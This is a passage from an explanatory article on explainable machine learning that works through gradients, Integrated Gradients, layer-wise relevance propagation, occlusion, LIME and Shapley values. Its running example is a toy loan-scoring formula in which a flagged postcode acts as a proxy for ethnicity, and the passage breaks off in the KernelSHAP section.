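# Explaining machine-learning models, and using the explanations to check fairness, privacy, robustness and causality

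## What explanations of models are and what they are used to check

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why it produces its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to score applicants, patients and defendants, and the people who run the models or live with the results often want to know the reasons for a score. Research on producing these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning. People wanted such explanations before the field existed. In the 1970s MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. This was easy because programmers had written the rules by hand, whereas a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples.

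Here, an "explanation" describes how a model works, not how the world works, a distinction drawn by Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For example, an explanation might show that a model gives low scores to people who are behind on their credit payments. It would not show whether falling behind causes people to default on their next loan, and the model could be wrong about that.

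### A model small enough to read, and models that are not

Mathematically, a model is a function. It takes in a list of features (a feature is one input variable, such as an income, a pixel or a word) and returns an output, such as a score or a category. Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants by this function:

f = 2I − D − Z·D

I is the applicant's income and D the applicant's debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Z is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode the lender has flagged, and 0 otherwise. Most residents of the flagged postcodes belong to a minority. The lender approves a loan when f is 4 or more. An applicant with an income of $30,000, a debt of $20,000 and a flagged postcode (I=3, D=2, Z=1) scores 2, so the lender declines the loan. A reference applicant with an income of $40,000, a debt of $10,000 and an unflagged postcode (I=4, D=1, Z=0) scores 7 and gets the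 loan.

The last term of this model makes debt weigh more heavily against people in flagged postcodes. Ethnicity is not in the formula, but the postcode is a proxy for it. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend. Because the whole formula is visible, readers can see how the model works and check any explanation of it against the formula.

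Models in commercial use seldom allow that. Rudin notes that a model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the trillion weights (the numbers set by training) of its language model Large 4 for anyone to download, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Reading Large 4's weights at one per second would take more than 30,000 years, and the reader would still not know what they do. The designers could not explain them either, because people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the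 Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of such networks.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict test of readability called "simulatability". A model passes if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The lender's formula passes. Linear models are generally easier to read than neural networks, but Lipton points out that passing depends on a model's size as well as its type. A linear model with a great many features, or a very deep decision tree, fails the test and could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

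### One prediction or the whole model

The declined applicant wants to know why the lender turned down this application, which calls for a local explanation, meaning an explanation of a single prediction. A bank regulator wants to know how the lender's model treats debt or postcode across everyone who might apply, which calls for a model-level explanation, or what much of the literature calls a "global" one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) hypothesizes that global explanations are useful for scientific understanding or detecting bias, and local explanations for justifying a particular decision.

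*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines global and local explanations for surrogate models, where a simple model T imitates the complex model f. A low-complexity T is a global explanation if it approximates f well over the whole region of inputs where people intend to use f. It is a local explanation at an input x* if it approximates f well inside a ball around x*, the set of all inputs x whose distance d(x, x*) is at most some radius r.

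The definition doesn't specify the distance d or the radius r, so someone has to choose them. For loan applicants, d must set how many dollars of debt are equivalent to a change of postcode, which the lender's formula doesn't determine. The choice matters because the surrogate fits the model well only inside the ball. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels whose change would most affect a model's output. Moving a single pixel of the input may produce a very different map.

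Besides surrogates, some explanations give each feature a score for its part in a prediction, and others show a slightly altered input that would have received a different decision.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

Most explanations of large models are post hoc, meaning that they are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. *GFGE* (2026), which clarifies the field's vocabulary, describes post hoc interpretability as the ability to derive information about a trained model with an additional analytic method. The alternative is to restrict the model's form from the start, such as to a few rules or a sum of a few terms, so that the model serves as its own explanation.

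Rudin argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. The long questionnaire also makes clerical mistakes more likely. If typists get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of forms will contain at least one error.

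There is also Rudin's logical argument that an explanation matching a black box perfectly would be the same function, so the black box could be thrown away. Any explanation worth having alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which 10%. This argument is persuasive against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but less so against narrower statements. For example, "With a lower debt, this applicant would have got the loan" can be exactly true of the lender's model without reproducing the rest of it.

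How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. On tables of meaningful features, the kind lenders hold, the loss looks small and sometimes disappears. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The black box had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, and the readable model had 0.900. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that also adds up separate effects, had a better average rank over a collection of regression datasets than XGBoost, a popular black box made of many decision trees. Small gaps do not settle the dispute in Rudin's favour. *Evaluating Explanation Methods* draws nearly the opposite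 conclusion from its own gap, that one may keep the more accurate black box, explain it afterwards, and lose little of what the readable model would have shown.

Models that are readable by design are harder to build for text. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attempts to build them, reports that such models were long limited to simple ones with few inputs, which could not handle complex language tasks. One attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, described by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions from concepts with human-readable labels, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of comparable open models. Those models were trained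 with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the shortfall is not due to readability alone. However, the company is reporting on its own product, and Madsen and colleagues say that the interpretability guarantee covers certain questions about an output and does not make the entire model understandable. For the most capable models, post hoc explanation is still usually the only kind available.

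### Why people ask for reasons at all

A model with a good record on test cases sometimes needs no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that work without explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it.

Elsewhere, they argue, the need for explanation comes from what they call incompleteness in the formal statement of the problem. Developers train a model to optimise a number and report a number when they test it, and the usual numbers only compare predictions with known right answers. People also want things from a model that they cannot fully express as such a number. Lipton, who makes much the same diagnosis, gives the example of a hiring algorithm that ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, where nobody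 can typically optimise the last two directly. Training will not optimise for whatever the number leaves out, and the test score will not show that it is missing. But if the system can give its reasons, a person can judge whether they are sound by standards that nobody could fully express as a number.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can put a figure on the uncertainty and reason with it. Nobody can put a figure on the ways a credit-scoring system might discriminate that nobody has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several such situations:

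- A scientist wants knowledge from a model, and has no complete definition of knowledge to optimise.
- An engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail.
- A lender wants a "fair" classifier, and the notion is too abstract to encode fully.
- A clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, compete, and nobody knows the exact terms of the trade.

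Among the properties that explanations are supposed to help check, four have short definitions in their paper. In slightly plainer words:

- Fairness: the system does not somehow discriminate against protected groups, whether explicit or implicit.
- Privacy: the method protects sensitive information in the data.
- Robustness: the algorithm reaches a certain level of performance even when its inputs or parameters vary.
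- Causality: the change in output that the model predicts after a perturbation will also occur in the real system.

These definitions are deliberately loose. A formal definition would have to specify what "somehow" and "sensitive" mean. Causality also differs from the other properties because it concerns the world outside the model. The lender's formula shows that the score rises when an applicant pays off debt, but finding out whether the applicant then becomes more likely to repay requires evidence from outside the model.

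Doshi-Velez and Kim also concede that researchers have formalised some notions of fairness and privacy and made rigorous progress on them without explanations. A lender that has chosen equal approval rates as its measure of fairness, for instance, can compute them from the list of decisions. Explanations then have a much narrower role, which is to help people choose between measures and, above all, discover problems that nobody thought to measure. Their example is gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Nobody intended the bias, and it became apparent only after the embeddings were built.

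### What has to hold for the argument to work

A person can use an explanation to check a property of a model, such as fairness, only if the explanation matches the model, the person reads it correctly, and what it shows bears on that property. Using an explanation method does not by itself ensure any of these conditions. *GFGE* notes that terms like "interpretable" and "explainable" describe capacities and do not guarantee fidelity to the model, causal validity or any benefit to the user.

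Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model it explains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that it matters most when somebody uses the explanation as evidence, such as when a doctor checks that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, or when a US lender states the principal reasons for refusing a loan, as the law requires. Rudin's account of COMPAS shows how a mismatch can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS seems not to be linear. An approximation can therefore use race and predict the scores well even if COMPAS itself never uses race. Rudin does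 not claim to know that COMPAS doesn't depend on race, only that ProPublica's approximation could not show that it does.

A faithful explanation must also be understood. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe how a method supplies information that improves a person's understanding of the system, which in turn enables that person to judge it. The setting affects how well each step works. Researchers can test understanding, for instance by asking people to predict the model's output for a new case, and Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three kinds of evaluation along these lines, with and without human subjects. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute, since they can be overconfident. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with accounts that are plausible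 but misleading, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

An explanation can be true and well understood but still not answer the question at hand. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier uses, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps are nearly identical, so they don't help explain why the classifier would choose either label. Similarly, "Your debt lowered your score" is true of the declined loan applicant and easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the lender treated the applicant fairly, because debt enters the formula once on its own and once through the postcode.

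Langer and colleagues distinguish between being able to tell whether a system has a property, such as fairness, and the system actually having it. Explanations mainly help people tell whether a system is fair, and someone still has to change the system if it isn't. When Langer and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2021, there was little evidence that explanations helped people even to tell. Of the 34 publications they list as linking explanations to fairness, 31 did not test the link empirically. They list four publications each for privacy and robustness, and none of those tested the link empirically.

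## Explaining a prediction by tiny changes to the input

The simplest way to probe a model is to change one feature of an input by a tiny amount, keep the others fixed, and see how much the output changes. As the change in the feature shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the change in output to the change in the feature approaches the partial derivative, ∂f/∂x_i for feature i. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives for all the features. Local sensitivity analysis uses the gradient at one input to explain the model's prediction there.

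For the lender's formula, f = 2I − D − Z·D, the derivatives are 2 for income, −1 − Z for debt and −D for postcode, treating Z as if it varied smoothly between 0 and 1. For the declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), they are 2, −2 and −2. Earning $1,000 more or paying off $1,000 of debt would each raise this applicant's score by 0.2. For someone with the same income and debt in an unflagged postcode, paying off $1,000 would add only 0.1, so the explanation applies to this applicant, not to the whole model.

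The derivatives also depend on the units. If income were measured in single dollars, its derivative would be 0.0002, and income would look irrelevant. Many versions of the method report only the absolute value or the square of the derivative. All three of the applicant's features then get the same score, which doesn't show that income helps and debt hurts.

### From weather forecasts to photographs

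Weather forecasters used derivatives this way long before anyone applied them to classifiers. A weather model takes in millions of numbers about today's atmosphere, and nudging each one would require a separate run. An adjoint model instead starts from a single number in the forecast, such as the wind energy over a region, and works backwards to compute its derivative with respect to every input in one pass. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the technique from 1986 and describes its later use to study a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast. The adjoint calculation is the same as backpropagation, which computes the derivatives used to train neural networks, so anyone who can train a network can also compute its sensitivities with little computation.

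Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining any classifier's prediction by the gradient of the predicted class probability. If a classifier outputs only labels, they fit a smooth model to those labels and use its gradient instead. Their main test used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient at each of 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutation and five counteract it. When they ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of the ten causes came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five antidotes came near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The gradients at individual compounds also showed that substructures called epoxides, which generally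 raised the predicted probability of mutation, had a gradient just below zero in steroids. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel of a photograph. It keeps the largest absolute value among the pixel's colour channels and displays the results as a saliency map. The researchers reasoned that, near any given image, a linear function approximates even a very complicated score, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The maps also contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest and failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on labels for whole images,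 not on object positions.

### What would change the score, and what produced it

An applicant can learn from sensitivity what would change the score, but not what produced it. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. The flower pixels can get high sensitivity, because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. But the evidence for a rooster is the bird's red comb and wattle, not the flowers.

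An attribution instead divides the output among the features, according to how much each contributed to the prediction relative to a reference input. Sensitivity and attribution can differ even in a linear model. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that in such a model sensitivity depends only on a feature's weight, while the feature's contribution is its weight times its value. For an applicant with no debt, the score still has a sensitivity of −1 to debt, although debt has taken nothing off the score.

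Derivatives can also miss a feature that did all the work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this one-feature function:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A function can rise from 0 at x=0 to 1 at x=1 and stay at 1 from there on. Its derivative at x=2 is 0, although increasing x from 0 has raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. A lender's score would saturate if income stopped counting above some cap. A rich applicant's sensitivity to income would then be zero even if most of the applicant's points came from income. Baehrens and colleagues had noticed a related problem at inputs where the class probability is at its peak, and suggested using second derivatives there. These can show that a feature matters but not in which direction, and they don't help where the function is completely flat.

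### Noisy maps

Saliency maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. To find out why, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved gradually from one image to a slightly altered copy that no person could tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Typical image networks are built from pieces like the max function above, whose slope jumps at the corner, and ordinary training does not make the slopes vary smoothly.

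Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to add random noise to the image n times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Here ∇f is the gradient, and each copy gets fresh noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies changed them little. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found the maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients.

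However, they judged this by eye and concede that the speckle might accurately show how the network works, so a tidier map isn't necessarily more faithful. The added noise can also push pixels outside the range that real images have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining speckle to such samples and puts its proportion at up to 12.62%. Averaging also does little about saturation. In the one-feature example, with x=2 and a σ of 0.2, a copy would have to land five standard deviations away to reach the sloping part of the curve.

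### Adding up derivatives along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around saturation by collecting derivatives all the way from a reference input x′ to the input x. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages each feature's derivative over the journey, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

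The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For the saturated function, with a reference of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average derivative, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

For the loan, the natural reference is the approved applicant (I=4, D=1, Z=0). Along the path, income is 4 − α, debt is 1 + α, and Z is α.

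| Feature | Distance moved | Derivative along the path | Average derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Debt | 1 | −1 − α | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | −(1 + α) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The attributions sum to −5, exactly the difference between the applicant's score of 2 and the reference score of 7. This property is called completeness. Multiplying the distances by only the derivatives at the applicant would give −2 for each feature and a total of −6, because the debt and postcode derivatives grow along the path from the reference to the applicant. For a network, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the scores.

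The method can expose odd associations that a model has learned. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, it showed that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". But the method doesn't show how features work together, as its inventors acknowledge. For example, −0.5 of the −1.5 for debt comes from the term Z·D and would vanish if the lender stopped flagging postcodes, but the applicant can't learn this from the three numbers.

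The attributions also depend on the reference input. If we use an all-zero input instead of the approved applicant, income gets 6, debt −3 and postcode −1, which sum to the applicant's score of 2. Income now counts most in the applicant's favour, whereas it counted most against them when the reference was the approved applicant. Both answers are right, because the applicant's income of $30,000 is more than zero but less than the approved applicant's $40,000. Higgs and colleagues describe the same effect in a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. The attributions covered much of the tropics and subtropics when the reference was zero, but highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans when it was the average for 1850–1880.

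Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four new sets of conditions that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods. But a uniqueness proof doesn't settle which reference to use or ensure that the points on the path are realistic. The midpoint of the path to the declined applicant, for example, represents somebody who lives half in a flagged postcode, and a network may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data.

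### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, uses the inside of the network. A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons, and each neuron adds up the values from the layer before, multiplied by weights. LRP takes the final output as an amount of "relevance" to share out. It works backwards, splitting each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what each one supplied:

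R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / Σ_i a_i·w_ik) × R_k

R_j is the relevance of neuron j, a_j its value, and w_jk the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer. The inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. Because the shares add up to one, every layer has the same total relevance as the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this conservation to electric current, which divides at a junction without loss.

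Suppose a network with two inputs computes max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, its output is 1. The last neuron receives 3 from the first input and −1 from the second, a total of 2. The constant −1 is left out of this total because it doesn't come from an input. The first input therefore gets 3/2 of the relevance, or 1.5, and the second gets −1/2, or −0.5.

Because LRP's scores are signed, it could mark "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as evidence against the label in a text that a network had classed as medical, which unsigned sensitivity scores could not do. Samek, Wiegand and Müller also compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on images and text, and LRP was better at finding the pixels and words that the predictions depended on.

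Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can explain two identical functions differently. The network max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)) gives the same output as the one above for every input. But its last neuron receives 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so LRP's attributions become 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The objection is serious for an applicant, because two lenders with identical scores for everyone could give different reasons. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

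LRP users must also choose a rule, because Bach and colleagues define the method by conservation conditions that many rules satisfy. Some popular rules pass back only the positive contributions. LRP also depends on a reference, even though the user never picks one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that on networks made of max functions without added constants, a standard LRP rule reduces to multiplying each feature by its derivative, which measures contributions relative to an all-zero input. They conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them.

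### A test against known physics

With most networks, nobody knows what a correct explanation would look like. Higgs and colleagues found a case where the physics supplies one. The Lorenz-63 system is a set of three equations, derived from a simplified model of convection, whose solutions are chaotic:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation in unseen data. Because they knew the equations, they could also calculate, without the network, how a small change in the starting state alters the true outcome. This true derivative is the correct answer for sensitivity. Multiplying it by the state gave a reference answer for LRP and feature-times-derivative.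 Adding it up along a path gave another for Integrated Gradients and for Shapley values, which are computed by replacing features.

They then compared seven explanation methods with these answers at 500 points. Sensitivity and the LRP group were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). Each kind of method came closest to the answer built for it. If we leave out one LRP rule that ignores negative contributions, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the non-matching one. The signs depended less on which answer was used, agreeing with the matching answer in at least 90% of cases and with the non-matching one in 65–76%. A sensitivity map and an attribution map can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

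More surprisingly, the explanations differed most from the physics where the forecasts were best. In the corridor between the lobes, small changes grow fast in some directions and hardly at all in others. The more uneven this stretching was, the closer six of the seven methods came to their matching answers (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 between unevenness and explanation error). The network's forecast errors rose with unevenness, though only weakly (0.23). Higgs and colleagues suggest that a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well inside a lobe, where errors grow slowly, but that in the corridor it has to get the main direction of growth right.

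The plain gradient is exactly the network's derivative, so any difference between it and the derivative given by the physics is an error in the network, not in the explanation. The error measure may account for part of the pattern, because it compares only directions, and a match is easier where one direction dominates. The result also comes from one small network with three inputs, and nobody has yet tested whether the same gap appears in working forecast systems.

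Comparisons with adjoint models show that large weather networks can go wrong in this way. Higgs and colleagues report one study of the cyclone Xynthia in which an AI model and a physics-based model were both most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. In another, the derivatives of the AI model GraphCast were numerically exact, but its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large.

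## Explaining a prediction by removing or replacing parts of the input

We can measure what a feature's presence contributes to a prediction by removing the feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs. A derivative instead measures the effect of changing the feature slightly. Removal works on any model we can run, including decision trees, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere. But most models can't run with a feature missing, so we have to replace it with something, and the explanation depends on the replacement we choose.

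### Covering one part at a time

The simplest method of this kind is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the output depended on the objects or their surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, one late layer responded most strongly to the lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel.

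The size of the square affects how sharp or smooth the map is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise.

In the loan example, occlusion replaces the declined applicant's features (I=3, D=2, Z=1) one at a time with the approved applicant's (I=4, D=1, Z=0). Each replacement raises the score from 2 to 4, so income, debt and postcode get −2 each. These add up to −6, although the applicants' scores differ by only 5. Replacing either the debt or the postcode removes a shared part of the penalty Z·D, which occlusion counts twice.

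Occlusion can also underestimate the importance of inputs when any one of them is enough to produce the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so occlusion would assign no importance to either. The same mistake would occur if a lender accepted anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant had both.

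Features in real data often partly duplicate one another, though exact duplicates are rare. In a forecasting test with two equally noisy copies of one signal, *TempShap* (2026) found that removing one feature at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value. On a dataset with little redundancy, this method performed about as well as methods that remove features in combination.

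### LIME: a simple model fitted to altered copies

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many parts at once and works out afterwards what each contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. The model itself may use quite different features.
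2. Make thousands of copies with random parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches. LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on each copy z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)²/σ²), so that copies close to the original input x count most. The number σ is called the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K parts to these outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

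In one formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy z still has. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which LIME makes infinite if g uses more than K parts. To find a good g quickly, LIME first picks K parts with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, a laptop took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees and about 10 minutes to explain one from a large image network.

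Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation consisted largely of words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on the held-out posts couldn't reveal the classifier's reliance on such words, because those posts came from the same collection.

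LIME can't explain some model behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible, so switching patches off can't explain the label. A linear model can also fit poorly even near the input, though LIME can measure how well the linear model fits the copies and report that to the user.

The kernel width, σ, is harder to deal with. In the loan example, the three features are the parts, and we switch a part off by giving it the approved applicant's value. We fit the linear model to all eight combinations, using the number of parts switched off as the squared distance. Income gets a coefficient of −2 at any width. Debt gets −1 − p, where p is the proportion of the total weight on copies that keep the flagged postcode. Debt's coefficient therefore changes with σ, and each value is right for the neighbourhood that σ defines. When σ is tiny,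 p is nearly 1 and debt gets about −2, as in occlusion. Debt gets −1.73 at σ = 1 and about −1.5 when σ is very large.

The width has larger effects on real models. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data and got drastically different explanations at different widths, including one at σ = 0.1 in which every coefficient was zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a 2020 analysis of the version for tables, shows that a coefficient can even change sign with the width, so the same feature can count for the prediction at one width and against it at another. It recommends large widths, where this is less likely. But *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider kernels fit the model less closely, although they gave more stable results when LIME was rerun with fresh random copies. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), there is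 still no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width.

### Shapley values: averaging over every combination

Shapley values replace the choice of neighbourhood with a fixed averaging rule. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied them to predictions, treating the features as the members and the change in the output as the earnings.

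Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the values of the input we are explaining, and the others have substitute values. For a model with d features, feature i gets

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials come from averaging over all the orders in which the features can be switched, one by one, from their substitute values to their real ones. Feature i's Shapley value is the average change in the output when i is switched.

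The loan has three features and therefore eight sets:

| Features taken from the declined applicant | Income, debt, postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 7 |
| Income | 3, 1, 0 | 5 |
| Debt | 4, 2, 0 | 6 |
| Postcode | 4, 1, 1 | 6 |
| Income and debt | 3, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Income and postcode | 3, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Debt and postcode | 4, 2, 1 | 4 |
| All | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Switching the income always lowers the score by 2, so income gets −2. Switching the debt lowers it by 1 if the postcode is unflagged and by 2 if it is already flagged. The postcode is switched before the debt in half of the orders, so debt gets the average, −1.5, and by the same reasoning so does postcode. The total is −5, the whole difference between the applicants' scores.

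Integrated Gradients gave the same three numbers as the Shapley values. The two methods agree here because the lender's formula only adds and multiplies different features, but they can differ on neural networks. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with zero as the reference, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.33 and 0.67.

Shapley values also work for "1 OR 1". If we know neither input, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4. Knowing that both inputs are 1 raises the chance to 1. The inputs share this increase of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8.

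Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always contribute the same get the same, a member who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) extended this result to a class of explanation methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, and called their version SHAP. Within this class, only Shapley values match the output exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's number when the model changes to rely on it more. As with Integrated Gradients, the uniqueness proof does not determine which values to substitute for missing features, so someone still has to choose them.

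Equal sharing also seems natural to people, at least in simple cases. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a model in which a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an even split, which is also what Shapley values give. But the symptoms played identical roles in that model, so the study doesn't show what people would find natural when the roles differ.

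*MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can get a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once all the others are known. This happens because the value is an average over different orders of adding features, and the feature still helps in orders where it comes early. A positive value therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the feature.

### Avoiding 2^d runs of the model

With d features there are 2^d sets of features, so the calculation takes 8 runs of the model for three features and more than a billion for 30. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided running the model on every set by averaging over a random sample of feature orders.

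KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses LIME's regression instead. They proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if we drop the complexity penalty and replace the closeness weights with

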